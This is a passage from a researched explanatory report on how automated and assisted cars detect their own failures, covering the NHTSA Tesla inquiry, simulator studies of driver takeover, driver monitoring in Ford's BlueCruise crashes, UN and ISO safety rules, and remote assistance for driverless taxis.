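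Raw values can't restore detail that the sensor never recorded. If the sun pushes two patches of an image to the maximum value of 4,095, they are identical in the raw data. Dense fog and dust are a different problem because they block or scatter light before it reaches the lens. Tesla's claim, as NHTSA reports it, concerns glare, so even if it is correct, the car would still need to detect fog and dust and warn the driver about them.

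NHTSA has asked whether the crashed cars had the technique and whether it would have improved detection and the system's response in each crash. It has also asked whether Tesla adjusted the failsafe thresholds because of the technique. A monitor tuned to the old images might raise false alarms about scenes that the controller can now handle. If Tesla loosened the thresholds to prevent that, it would need new tests in fog and dust to check that the monitor still detected them.

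### Where the investigation stands

Tesla's answers to NHTSA were due on 12 August 2026. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) records that on 6 August the agency extended the deadline to 23 September for eight of the 24 requests, including those on photon counting, "Radar Saves Us", the individual crashes, the list of driver alerts and false braking. The original deadline still applied to the rest, including those for time intervals, alarm counts and the reasons for the yellow alert.

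As of early December 2026, there appears to have been no recall, no closing report and no published answers from Tesla. NHTSA uses an engineering analysis to decide whether to seek a recall. FOX 13 Seattle's *NHTSA heightens investigation into Tesla's driver-assistance system* (2026), citing Reuters, describes the analysis as a requirement before a recall can proceed, but NHTSA can also close a case at this stage without one.

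The answers may stay private even if Tesla has given them in full. NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025) states that an earlier Tesla response has no public version because the company requested confidentiality for all of it. Tesla's *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2025) sought similar protection for marked material in a submission about 22 reported incidents, and its *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2026) did so for another eight. Carmakers have a legitimate interest in protecting their software from competitors, but alarm counts and warning times reveal much less about how it works than code or training data would. NHTSA could ask Tesla to release those figures alone.

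## How well human drivers catch failures the car does not report

No monitor tested so far catches every failure in a car's software, so someone else has to watch for the ones it misses. In a Level 2 car that is the driver, who can often see through the windscreen what the software has got wrong, as the Mountain View driver did on two earlier trips. The need for drivers to watch doesn't mean they can do it well. That depends on whether they notice the failure, realise that the car won't deal with it, and still have time to act.

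### Continuous, periodic and on-request supervision

Level 2 requires drivers to supervise continuously, but many check only periodically, looking up from a screen every few seconds or touching the wheel when the car prompts them. Level 3 relies on takeover requests, which the car does not issue when a failure is silent.

Periodic checks are too slow for a fast drift. If a drift takes the car out of its lane in t seconds, the driver needs r seconds to recognise it and start steering, and checks come every T seconds, the chance that a check comes in time is

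(t − r) / T

or certainty if the result is more than 1. At motorway speed, a heading error of one degree takes the car over the line in about 1.6 seconds. If the driver looks up every five seconds and needs one second to respond, the chance is 0.6/5, or 12%. If the only check is a prompt every 15 seconds, it is 4%. To catch every such drift, the driver would have to look up every 0.6 seconds, which is close to watching continuously. Periodic checks do work for slow failures. If the car has seven seconds before it reaches the far edge of an empty shoulder, looking up every five seconds is enough.

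### Silent steering failures in a simulator

Mole, Pekkanen and colleagues (2020), in *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures*, measured how quickly people correct a steering failure when they are already watching for one. Twenty staff and students at the University of Leeds supervised a simulated car driving itself round bends at about 18 mph. Partway through each 15-second trial, the car began to turn slightly too much or too little, as it might if it followed the wrong marking. Without a correction, it would have left the road about 2 to 20 seconds later. Participants rested their hands on the wheel and pulled a paddle to take over. Each completed 192 trials, half of them while listening for particular letters in a stream of sounds.

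They did well, leaving the road in only nine trials, or 0.25% of the total. Without the listening task, a straight line describes the average timing:

m = 0.33 + 0.36t

Here t is the time between the start of the failure and the moment the car would leave the road, and m is how much of that time remains when the driver takes over. If t is 2.2 seconds, the driver takes over after about 1.1 seconds, with 1.1 seconds to spare. If t is 7.1 seconds, the driver takes over after about 4.2 seconds. Drivers therefore use almost two-thirds of any extra time a gentler failure gives them, perhaps because they don't act on a small error until it builds up.

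The listening task reduced the margin by about 0.1 seconds and made the first steering correction about 12% smaller. Variation in how quickly the same driver responded from trial to trial mattered more. It accounted for about 61% of the spread in the model's predictions, and differences between drivers accounted for 35%. Excluding slow drivers would therefore leave most of the spread in place.

Mole and colleagues used these results to estimate how often drivers would take over too late, defined as having less than half a second left. For a failure that gives drivers two seconds to respond, the estimate was 1.3%, or 4.4% with the listening task. They call this a best case, since the participants knew that failures were coming, faced no traffic and had little else to look at. Earlier research on takeover requests suggests that surprise adds about a second to the response. With that delay,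 the model predicts that the car would leave its lane in more than 75% of failures where it went straight on at a typical motorway or rural bend.

That last prediction is a rough extrapolation, because the rural bend gives the driver 1.6 seconds, less than any failure in the experiment did. Drivers could also have less time in real conditions, because the calculation treats the car as a single point. The side of a car 1.9 metres wide would cross the line after about 1.1 seconds instead of 1.6 on the rural bend, and after about 1.9 seconds instead of 2.7 on the motorway.

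### Running wide in a bend

Paula, Bauder and colleagues (2023), in *Impact of Partially Automated Driving Functions on Forensic Accident Reconstruction*, tested drivers who were not expecting a failure. They modelled the failure on road tests of Volkswagen's Travel Assist and Tesla's Autopilot, in which a car could run wide into the oncoming lane in a tight bend. European rules limit the sideways acceleration such a system may apply to 3 m/s², so it can follow a bend with a 190-metre radius only up to about 86 km/h. In the road tests, the takeover request appeared about a second after the car had crossed the centre line.

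Thirty-two people drove the simulated route. The system steered without a mistake for 8.7 km, then ran wide in a 190-metre bend as another vehicle approached. One participant, who had little confidence in such systems, was already steering by hand. All of the other 31 crossed into the oncoming lane. Their reactions, timed from the moment the car touched the centre line, had three parts:

| Part of the reaction | Average time |
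|---|---|
| Until the hands first move | 0.37 s |
| Until the driver starts to steer | 0.44 s |
| Until the wheel reaches its furthest angle | 0.65 s |
| Total | 1.46 s |

Participants needed the middle step because 29 of the 31 had their hands on or between their knees. The cars spent an average of 1.9 seconds in the oncoming lane, which they entered when the other vehicle was only 2.75 seconds away. Paula and colleagues showed the takeover message earlier than the real cars had, but it still came after participants had realised they needed to act.

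Nobody in this study drove the bend manually for comparison, so it doesn't show how much the automation slowed drivers' reactions. Paula and colleagues cite a simulator study by Shen and colleagues that makes this comparison. When a sudden crosswind pushed the car out of its lane, drivers took an average of 1.27 seconds to steer if the system had been driving and 0.69 seconds if they had been steering themselves. In *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, another simulator study, drivers also reacted later to hazards, and with less time left before a collision, when the system was driving.

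Running wide in a bend is one failure that a car could predict. If it knows its speed and the bend's radius, it can calculate the sideways acceleration it will need and warn the driver in advance. Paula and colleagues recommend a warning at least 1.74 seconds ahead. That may be too short, because they get this figure by adding the upper limits of their estimates for the three parts of the average driver's reaction. If those parts vary independently, about a quarter of drivers would need longer. The SRP probe's alarms also came late, an average of 1.4 to 1.7 seconds before the failures it caught, so a typical driver with hands off the wheel would finish turning the wheel at about the moment of failure.

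### Crashing while looking at the obstacle

Drivers can also see a problem and still not act. *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018) describes experiments on a Swedish test track with a Volvo that seemed to drive itself but was operated by a safety driver in the back seat. Participants supervised for 30 minutes as the car followed another vehicle at up to 70 km/h. The vehicle ahead then suddenly left the lane, revealing a stationary balloon car or a rubbish bag about three seconds away. The Volvo did not brake or give a warning.

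Of the 76 drivers who faced this situation, 21 (28%) crashed with their eyes on the object. The researchers had told participants about the system's limits, including that they might have to intervene for objects in the lane. Reminders during the drive had also kept their eyes on the road and, where required, their hands on the wheel.

*Driver conflict response during supervised automation* (Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues, 2021) examined video of the same 76 people. Thirty had to keep their hands on the wheel and 46 didn't, but the two groups responded at similar times and crashed at similar rates. Some drivers hit the object without ever touching the wheel. With groups this small, the study could have missed a difference in crash rates of about 15 percentage points, but the results don't suggest that a hands-on rule solves the problem.

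Trust was more closely related to crashing. Every driver who crashed reported high trust in the car's ability to handle the situation, and 95% of them said they had expected the car to act. Victor and colleagues call this an expectation mismatch, in which the driver sees the object but wrongly predicts that the car will avoid it.

Participants answered the questions about trust after the event, when anyone who had just driven into a rubbish bag had an obvious reason to report having relied on the car. The glance data don't have this problem, because researchers recorded them during the preceding half-hour. About 70% of the drivers who crashed had looked relatively little at the road ahead, so inattention probably contributed as well.

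A similar expectation could delay a driver's response to a lane drift. Lane-centring systems constantly correct small drifts, so a driver who sees the car move towards the line has good reason to wait for it to steer back. Waiting half a second would use nearly a third of the 1.6 seconds available.

### Failures with and without a prompt

In *The automation effect*, a thesis at Chalmers University of Technology, Pipkorn (2020) compares that experiment with another in which drivers didn't have to supervise and the car issued a takeover request shortly before a hazard came into view. Every driver resumed control and none crashed. They handled the hazard about as well as they did after driving manually, whether the car had been driving itself for a short or a longer period.

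The experiments differed in more than the prompt, so they don't show that a prompt would have kept the 21 drivers from crashing. In the second experiment, the request to take over came before the hazard was visible, so people were already driving when they met it. The automated periods were also under 15 minutes instead of 30, and the drivers had a different role. The comparison does suggest that people can take over safely if the car gives them enough notice.

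The car can give that notice only if it detects that it will soon need help, so takeover requests are only as reliable as the self-monitoring behind them. Drivers still have to watch for the failures that the monitor misses, but a driver who has received several timely requests may come to assume that every failure will trigger one.

### The irony of automation

In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the difficulty of supervising automation in industrial control. Automation takes over the routine work and leaves people to monitor it and step in when it fails. But people are bad at monitoring for rare events, and the less they operate the system themselves, the less prepared they are to take over. Victor and colleagues describe the same problem in cars, where drivers become less attentive and less able to resume control as the automation improves.

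The number of crashes from silent failures depends on both the car and the driver. It equals f × q, where f is the number of silent failures that would cause a crash unless the driver acted, and q is the share of those failures that the driver misses.

| | Failures per million km (f) | Share missed (q) | Crashes per million km |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor system | 100 | 1% | 1 |
| Better system | 10 | 20% | 2 |
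| Excellent system | 0.1 | 60% | 0.06 |

The better system fails a tenth as often as the poor one but crashes twice as often, because its driver has stopped watching closely. This effect has a limit, since a driver can't miss more than 100% of failures. If the poor system's driver misses 1%, any system that fails less than a hundredth as often must crash less. The risky stage is in between, when the car is reliable enough for drivers to relax but still needs them to catch its failures.

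The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), an investigation of two Ford crashes, cites laboratory evidence that people are worse at spotting hazards when hazards are rare. In one study, half of the driving clips contained a hazard, and people detected hazards with 80% accuracy after seeing less than half a second of video. In another, only 1% of scenes contained a hazard, and people missed sudden, obvious ones 57% of the time. These percentages won't apply to real driving, where people see more than a brief clip.

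The driving experiments also suggest that people catch failures more often when they expect them. People left the road 0.25% of the time in the Leeds simulator, where every trial contained a failure, while 28% crashed on the Volvo track, where nothing went wrong for the first half hour. The tasks were very different, so expectation explains only part of the gap.

Ordinary driving gives people even less practice. If a car fails silently once every 50,000 km, someone who drives it 15,000 km a year will face a failure about every three years. Between failures, nothing bad happens when the driver looks away.

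### How a car monitors its driver

Carmakers try to counter this with driver monitoring, which usually measures hands, gaze or both.

Many cars use torque, the twisting force on the steering wheel, to infer whether the driver is holding it. In the hands-on mode of BlueCruise, Ford's Level 2 system, the first alert comes after 15 seconds without torque. The inference can be wrong in both directions. Tesla drivers quoted in *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements* describe being told to hold the wheel when their hands were already on it, and a weight attached to the wheel can register as a hand. Torque is also a poor sign of attention. During the trip that ended in the fatal 2016 Tesla crash with a lorry, Autopilot was on for 37 minutes and detected torque for a total of 25 seconds. A capacitive sensor detects touch, so the driver doesn't need to pull on the wheel, but it is no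 better at showing whether the driver is paying attention.

Gaze monitoring is more direct. In the Fords that the NTSB investigated, a camera on the steering column tracked the driver's head and eyes, and software assigned the gaze to a zone, such as the windscreen, the instrument panel or the central screen. The software counted drivers as attentive only when they looked at the windscreen. A driver who looked elsewhere for five seconds received an alert. If the driver still didn't look back, the alerts became more urgent, and eventually the car braked to walking pace or a stop.

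A forward glance of 0.2 seconds reset the five-second timer. A driver could therefore look away for 4.8 seconds, glance up for 0.2 and repeat, looking away 96% of the time without triggering an alert. At 120 km/h, the car would travel 160 metres each time the driver looked away.

A stricter timer would help, but no gaze measurement can show whether the driver understands the need to act. The Volvo drivers who crashed were looking at the object, so a camera would have classed them as attentive. The clearest sign of understanding is that the driver begins to brake or steer, but by the time a monitor can detect that the driver hasn't done so, it is usually too late.

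### The BlueCruise crashes

In both crashes in the NTSB's March 2026 report, a 2022 Ford Mustang Mach-E with BlueCruise in hands-free mode hit a stationary vehicle at night.

| | San Antonio, Texas | Philadelphia, Pennsylvania |
|---|---|---|
| Date | 24 February 2024 | 3 March 2024 |
| Speed and limit | 75 mph, limit 70 | 72 mph, limit 45 |
| Deaths | 1 | 2 |
| Last alerts to look at the road | 29 and 8 s before impact | 26 s before impact |
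| Gaze in the last 5 s | On the road for 1 s in total | Towards the windscreen, probably at a phone |
| Driver monitor's assessment | Attentive, medium to high confidence | Attentive, high confidence |
| Braking or evasive steering | None | None |

BlueCruise did not give a useful warning of the stopped vehicle in either case. In Philadelphia, the software requested a collision alert in the last 0.2 seconds before the crash, and investigators don't know whether it reached the driver. Ford had designed the cruise control not to slow for stationary vehicles at speeds above 65 mph, because the sensors can mistake signs and bridges for stopped cars, causing the car to brake for no reason. The owner's manual didn't specifically mention this limit. Automatic emergency braking was switched on in both cars but didn't activate.

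The San Antonio driver was following directions to a charging station. In the last five seconds before impact, the driver looked at the central screen three times, for 1.4, 1.6 and 1.0 seconds, and glanced back at the road after each one, for 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 seconds. Each look at the screen was shorter than the two-second maximum that NHTSA recommends to designers of in-car devices. The road was straight and lit and gave a clear view of the car ahead for about 12 seconds, but the driver's glances at the road were too short to recognise that the car wasn't moving. The NTSB calculates that the driver spent 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds looking away from the road.

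In Horrey and Wickens's earlier simulator study of manual driving, which the NTSB cites, a hazard appeared just after the driver looked back at the road. Drivers who looked away for more than 1.6 seconds averaged 2 seconds to respond and crashed more often. Those who looked away for less than 1.1 seconds took 1.5 seconds and never crashed. Both response times are longer than any of the glances at the road in San Antonio.

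In the Philadelphia crash, the monitor recorded the driver's gaze incorrectly. An image from two seconds before the crash shows the driver holding what looks like a phone at the top of the steering wheel. When investigators had another person look at a phone held in the same position in a similar car, the system always recorded the gaze as on the windscreen. The driver was also drunk, with an estimated blood alcohol level of 0.14 to 0.19 grams per decilitre against a legal limit of 0.08, so a better camera might not have prevented the crash.

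Ford's driver monitor failed much like the road monitors in earlier sections, by confidently reporting that nothing was wrong. The driver and the automation also aren't independent layers of protection. The NTSB attributes both drivers' inattention partly to overreliance on the automation, which usually worked.

Euro NCAP, the European safety-rating programme, uses a stricter test. For top ratings, a system must warn a driver who looks away for more than three seconds at a time, or for a total of 10 seconds in any 30, and only a two-second look at the road resets the count. The San Antonio driver exceeded the 10-second limit. Another alert might have helped, but the driver had already received two in half a minute and looked away again after each. The NTSB asked Ford to add warnings for repeated short glances and to distinguish looking at the road from looking at a phone in front of it.

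### Assistance with a driver, or a driver alone

None of this proves that supervised systems make driving more dangerous. Drivers also look at their phones without assistance, and a system that keeps the car in its lane when they do may prevent crashes. The fair comparison is between the same driver with and without the system.

Suppose that people driving alone have 20 crashes per 100 million km, and that assistance prevents 40% of these, or eight. Suppose also that the system fails silently, in a way that would cause a crash, once every 100,000 km, or 1,000 times in the same distance. The system then reduces crashes only if the driver misses fewer than eight of those 1,000 failures, or 0.8%. If failures were ten times rarer, the driver could miss nearly 8% of them and the system would still reduce crashes. Assistance could therefore reduce crashes in some cars and increase them in others.

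Supporters of automation often cite an NHTSA figure, repeated in the Chalmers papers, that attributes 94% of crashes to drivers. It shows many human errors to prevent, but it doesn't include the crashes that drivers avoid, and a supervised system still depends on a driver.

US crash reports can't show how well drivers catch these failures. Ford reported 35 crashes or other incidents involving its Level 2 systems between July 2021 and December 2025, three of them fatal, but a count without the distance driven gives no crash rate. The count is probably incomplete too. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later, from the driver's post on an online forum, and of the Philadelphia crash a month later, from the NTSB's investigators. In 2017 the NTSB recommended that NHTSA require carmakers to report how far their cars travel with these systems engaged, but NHTSA still hasn't done so.

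Even a crash rate per kilometre could mislead, because drivers use these systems mostly where driving is easy and may switch them off when conditions get difficult. A useful study would compare similar drivers and cars on the same kinds of road, and include crashes just after the system disengages. It would also need to separate the effect of automated steering from that of emergency braking, which works even when automated steering is off.

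The NTSB cites several studies on real roads in which people using Level 2 systems, which drivers must supervise, used phones and screens more or looked away from the road for longer than when driving manually. This makes them more likely to miss a failure, but the studies don't show whether they crash more often overall.

### Designs that keep drivers engaged

Written instructions seem to help drivers little. In a second test in Paula and colleagues' simulator, the car braked hard for no reason with a lorry close behind, and the driver could override the braking only by pressing the accelerator. Half of the 32 participants had read how to do this shortly beforehand. Only seven of the 32 did it before the car stopped, and those who had read the instructions did no better than the rest.

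Reminders kept the Volvo drivers' eyes on the road, but some of them did not understand that they had to act. On public roads, people may also treat a reminder as a task to complete before letting go of the wheel again. In a 2025 study that the NTSB cites, drivers using a hands-on system received a first hands-off warning every 3.2 miles on average, or about every three minutes at 60 mph.

The way the car steers may matter more. The NTSB cites research by Fuchs and colleagues on cooperative steering, which lets the driver adjust the car's path with little force and without switching the system off. The car holds the centre of the lane less precisely, but drivers stay more engaged, partly because they can feel that the steering is imperfect. A 2025 study by Reagan and colleagues found that people did considerably more side tasks with a newer system, which steered for longer without interruption,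 than with an older one from the same carmaker.

Cooperative steering can keep drivers engaged, but it lets the car wander more within its lane, which leaves less room when something goes wrong. A car with 0.85 metres to spare on each side when centred might have only 0.65 if it normally strays up to 20 centimetres, and a one-degree error would then take it over the line in about 1.2 seconds instead of 1.6. An engaged driver with both hands on the wheel might still do better than a relaxed one with the extra 0.4 seconds, since participants in Paula and colleagues' study needed about that long just to get their hands to the wheel and start steering. Drivers using hands-free systems such as BlueCruise don't get this benefit because they aren't touching the wheel.

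In a survey by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which the NTSB also cites, 12% to 52% of owners, depending on the manufacturer, were comfortable treating their Level 2 system as fully self-driving. Owners who were more comfortable with this also reported doing more things other than driving. Victor and colleagues conclude that designers should either build automation that doesn't rely on the driver or make it unmistakable that the system only assists and the driver has to lead.

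## Who must notice a failure under the rules, and what happens next

Drivers often miss failures that the car doesn't report, yet the rules for Level 2 cars rely on drivers to catch them. Two regulations from the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), which many countries outside the United States use to approve new models, show how this duty moves to the car as automation increases. *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) covers driver control assistance, which is Level 2, and *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers automated lane keeping on motorways at up to 130 km/h, which is Level 3.

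### What each regulation requires

| | Regulation 171 (Level 2) | Regulation 157 (Level 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Failed parts | Must be able to detect failures that affect safety, such as a blocked or misaligned sensor | Must check continuously for failures and confirm how far its sensors can detect objects |
| Conditions beyond its limits | Must "aim to detect" them | Must recognise every situation in which the driver has to take over |
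| When it warns | Immediately if it identifies that it has passed a limit, and with "appropriate lead time" if it is approaching one | Immediately on detecting a failure, and early enough to stop before a known event such as a motorway exit |
| Time for the driver | No fixed time, but the driver must be able to control the result | Normally at least 10 seconds before the car begins an automatic stop |
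| If nobody responds | Stops if the driver ignores repeated warnings to pay attention | Stops |

In Regulation 171, "shall" marks a requirement that the system must always meet, while "shall aim to" allows for circumstances in which it can't. The system must always detect a blocked sensor, but it only has to aim to detect its own limits. If it can't detect a limit, the carmaker must document this and convince the approval authority that it doesn't make the system unsafe. A Level 2 car can therefore drive past its limits without warning the driver and still comply, largely because the driver is supposed to be watching.

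Regulation 157 is much stricter as written. The system must not cross a lane marking unintentionally, so a car that follows old lane lines out of its lane has broken the rule even if no part has failed. But carmakers declare the types of situation that will trigger a takeover request, and inspectors assess the car partly from that documentation. The inspectors therefore have no evidence about situations that nobody thought to list or test, even though the rule applies there too.

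The fixed time limits in Regulation 171 concern the driver's attention. If the driver looks away, the first warning must come within 5 seconds, a stronger one within 8 and an instruction to take control within 13. The car must begin its response to an unavailable driver within 18 seconds, in which it would travel 540 metres at 30 metres per second. Neither bad steering by the car nor an attentive driver's misplaced trust in it starts any of these timers.

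Under Regulation 171, a look at the road as short as 0.2 seconds can also count as renewed attention, the same length that reset the timer in Ford's BlueCruise. The regulation requires some response to repeated short glances away, which Ford's timer did not provide, but it lets the carmaker choose the method.

These figures come from the original 2024 text, which UNECE has since amended. GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulations, lists an April 2026 proposal to let systems withhold hands-on requests on motorway-like roads at up to 130 km/h.

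### One failure, second by second

Suppose a Level 3 car is travelling at 130 km/h, or 36 metres per second, when its forward radar fails. Its cameras still work. Under Regulation 157, the sequence would be roughly as follows:

1. The car's self-check detects that the radar has stopped sending data. If this takes half a second, the car covers 18 metres.
2. The car immediately issues a takeover request, with a visual signal and a sound or vibration. If the driver is watching a film on the car's own screen, the film stops.
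3. The car keeps driving while it waits, and may slow down. Within four seconds it must make the request more urgent and add a vibration, such as a brief tug of the brakes.
4. If the driver hasn't responded, the car starts a minimal-risk manoeuvre, which is an automatic stop in the safest place it can reach. It normally can't start this until 10 seconds after the request. It switches on the hazard lights and aims to brake at no more than 4 m/s², which takes another 9 seconds and 163 metres.

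If the car holds its speed while it waits, it stops 19 seconds and about 520 metres after the takeover request. In the first 10 seconds it drives 361 metres with a known fault, more than twice the 150 metres that its sensors must cover at this speed. The wait is therefore safe only if the remaining equipment can still drive the car. For severe failures, Regulation 157 allows the car to begin stopping at once.

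Suppose the radar works but the cameras follow old lane lines. The sensors pass their checks and the software has a clear lane to follow, so the car issues no takeover request. Without that request, neither the 10-second wait nor the automatic stop begins.

The dependence on detection is easy to express. Let d be the share of failures that the car detects in time, r the share of those requests that the driver answers safely, and m the share of the remaining cases in which the car stops safely. The share of failures that end safely through this procedure is

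d × [r + (1 − r)m]

With d = 0.9, r = 0.9 and m = 0.99, this is 89.9%. A perfect driver would raise it only to 90%. Raising d to 0.99 instead would give 98.9%.

The car also has to detect a failure early. At 130 km/h, a one-degree heading error takes a centred car over the line in less than 1.4 seconds, so a 10-second takeover request is too slow and the car has to correct the error itself. Regulation 157 requires an immediate emergency manoeuvre if a collision is imminent, but the car has to detect that danger too.

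A silent failure can also be hard to find afterwards. Cars approved under Regulation 157 carry a recorder that logs takeover requests, automatic stops and the driver's interventions. If a driver notices a drift and steers back, the recorder must log a steering override, but it doesn't have to log whether the driver was correcting a mistake or steering for another reason. The takeover data that researchers use to train failure predictors has the same weakness.

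### Faults and insufficient performance

Two international standards for carmakers cover different kinds of hazard. ISO 26262 covers hazards caused by malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems, such as a dead radar or a software bug. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when a system works as built but its performance or specification isn't good enough, such as when it misreads a lane. It also covers foreseeable misuse by drivers.

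Under ISO 26262, engineers work out how long a fault can last before it creates a hazard. The time to detect the fault plus the time to respond must be shorter than that. If a steering fault would take the car over the line in 1.6 seconds, a monitor that detects it in 0.1 seconds and a backup that takes over in another 0.2 would be fast enough. For the most safety-critical functions, the standard also sets a target for design and monitoring to together cover at least 99% of the random hardware faults that could directly cause a hazard, weighted by how often they occur.

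Engineers can estimate that percentage because they can list a chip's parts and the ways each part fails, but they can't list every scene that a neural network might misread. Under ISO 21448, they therefore search for triggering conditions, such as low sun or old lane markings, and test how the system behaves in them. They try to reduce the number of known hazardous scenarios, and they look for unknown ones even after the cars are on sale. When a triggering condition appears during a drive, monitoring can help by restricting the system or warning the driver. The standard has no equivalent of the 99% coverage target.

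A rough way to tell the two kinds of problem apart is to imagine running the same software on a healthy computer with the same camera images. If the error disappears, a hardware fault probably caused it. If a learned controller follows the old lines again, its hardware is fine and its training has produced the wrong behaviour. Most failures of learned controllers are of this second kind. But a memory error can corrupt one of the network's weights, and a programmer's mistake can feed it images upside down. ISO 26262 covers both.

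Meeting the 99% target is therefore weak evidence about silent steering errors. The sentence in Regulation 157 that comes closest to addressing them is "A single perception malfunction without failure should not induce hazardous event." The carmaker must describe its strategy for this and satisfy the inspectors that it is safe. The quoted sentence sets no detection rate or warning time, and it uses "should", while the requirement to check for failures uses "shall".

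### When stopping is dangerous

A stationary car in a motorway lane endangers the traffic behind it. A driver approaching at 30 metres per second who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 6 m/s² needs 120 metres to stop. If the car stopped because of fog and visibility is 60 metres, that driver will see it too late to stop and will hit it unless there is room to swerve.

Regulation 157 deals with part of this problem. It requires the car to stop where the risk is lowest under the circumstances, and permits speeds above 60 km/h only if the car can change lanes during the manoeuvre, for example to reach a hard shoulder. But the failure may have disabled the sensors the car needs to check the next lane, and it may then have to stop in its lane. Slowing down is sometimes better than stopping, and the regulation's table treats 60 metres of sensor range as enough for 80 km/h.

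Stopping also makes false alarms dangerous. Suppose that continuing through a real failure causes a crash one time in 10, and that stopping in a live lane causes an equally bad crash one time in 1,000. Stopping is then safer than continuing only if the alarm has more than a 1% chance of being real. The hypothetical monitor described earlier, with a 1% false-alarm rate, raised 3,600 false alarms in 100 hours and had a 70% chance of catching the one real failure. Stopping at every alarm would, on average, cause 3.6 crashes and prevent 0.07.

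Railway crossings, tunnels and fire station exits are bad places to stop. A car that detects a problem just before places like these may do better to drive a little further before stopping, if it still can.

### The newer UN regulation

In June 2026 a UNECE forum approved what UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) calls the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving. The forum approved two parallel texts because countries belong to different vehicle agreements. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries that recognise one another's approvals, and Global Technical Regulation No. 26 is for countries, including the United States, that write the requirements into their own rules.

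Regulation 185 is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified member countries of the draft on 30 July. Unless more than a fifth of them object, it will take effect after six months, at the end of January 2027 at the earliest.

The new texts cover cars with and without a person ready to take over. *The UN GTR for ADS*, by the vehicle-security company Autocrypt, explains that a car relying on such a person must check that they are ready before handing over. If nobody takes over, the car must reach a "mitigated risk condition", a more accurate name than "minimal risk" because a stopped car can be dangerous.

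For self-monitoring, the main change is how a carmaker proves that its system is good enough. According to a meeting report reproduced in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft*, the rules rely more on the company's safety management, its safety case and monitoring after sale than on pass-or-fail tests. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, a commentary by the law firm Sidley, defines a safety case as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle is safe enough to sell. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) lists a June amendment on describing how each automated feature responds to failures, for instance by using a fallback, relying on redundant or diverse systems, or removing functions.

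I think this approach suits learned controllers better than a fixed track test, because a safety case can cover missed failures and false alarms across thousands of scenes. But it depends heavily on the assessors. A carmaker could argue convincingly about the faults its monitor detects and say little about the errors it can't detect, and outsiders might never see the figures.

Much remains unsettled in the papers from an October 2026 meeting, which GlobalAutoRegs summarises. A British paper lists reasons for a car to enter a mitigated risk condition, including collisions, faults, leaving the operational design domain and a failed handover. The car has to detect each one before it can respond. Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and a road-safety group want the text to require an automatic stop, instead of a handover, when a person wouldn't have time to take over. Japan has proposed a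 process for deciding whether end-to-end systems need their own requirements, because their decisions are hard to inspect and their errors are hard to reproduce.

Monitoring after sale can also miss failures. The European Commission tested simple warning measures on recordings of 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. The distance to the vehicle ahead separated crashes from normal driving with an AUROC of 0.883, and time to collision scored 0.832. Both measures performed well, but a car that fails to detect the vehicle ahead can't calculate either one.

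### China and the United States

China has gone further towards binding national rules. GlobalAutoRegs reports that its mandatory standard for Level 3 and Level 4 systems, GB 44721:2026, was published on 30 July 2026. It applies to new models from 1 July 2027 and to all models a year later. If the person in a Level 3 car fails to take over, the car must perform a minimal-risk manoeuvre and be able to change lanes during it. According to a meeting report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), China's representative said the country had based its rules on the UN draft and added more detailed provisions.

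The United States has no comparable federal requirement that an automated car detect its own driving errors. Carmakers certify their own vehicles, and federal guidance on automated driving is voluntary. In its *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), NHTSA asked for views on the draft global regulation, including whether it conflicted with US standards. Countries in the agreement are expected to begin adopting a regulation once the forum establishes it, but they can decline if they explain why. NHTSA is also updating its guidance, with possible chapters on remote assistance and safety cases, and is taking comments until 31 July 2027. For now, the agency acts mostly after problems appear, as in its investigation of Tesla's degraded cameras.

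### Help from a remote assistant

Passengers in a driverless taxi can't be expected to take over, so operators employ people who help from a distance. Another British paper from the October meeting, also summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, sorts this work into four kinds. In remote termination, the worker disables the automated system. In remote fleet management, the worker observes the cars without driving them. In remote assistance, the worker supplies information while the car continues to drive itself, and in remote driving, the worker controls the car.

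Waymo relies mainly on remote assistance. Its chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, told a US Senate hearing in February 2026 that the company's remote staff give guidance and don't drive the cars. Typically, the car contacts them when it encounters something confusing. A staff member looks at its camera views and answers a question, such as whether a road is closed, or suggests a path, but the car's software still decides how to drive.

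Remote assistance works well when a car detects that it needs help and can wait for an answer. It becomes harder to provide when many cars request it at once. If 1,000 cars each request help once an hour and each request takes 30 seconds, about eight assistants are busy on average. If each car requests help ten times an hour, about 83 are busy. Waymo had this kind of problem during a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025. According to Waymo, its cars could treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes requested confirmation, and the resulting backlog left some cars waiting and added to congestion. The British paper suggests that regulators may need to specify what a car does when the remote support it expects doesn't arrive.

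More staff wouldn't help with a failure that the car doesn't detect, because the car wouldn't call them. An assistant watching the video could notice the error by chance, but one person can't watch many cars continuously, and a drift out of a lane may last less than two seconds.

On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked but hit her, then stopped. Its software wrongly classified the crash as a side impact, after which it was programmed to pull over out of traffic. The taxi started moving again with the pedestrian trapped underneath and dragged her about 20 feet, at up to about 7 mph.

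Pulling over after a minor collision normally reduces risk. Here it caused further injury because the car had detected the crash without identifying what kind of crash it was. A remote assistant who saw the pedestrian could have told the car to stay where it was, but the software responded without waiting for advice. Cruise later recalled the software and changed it so that the cars would remain stationary after a similar crash.
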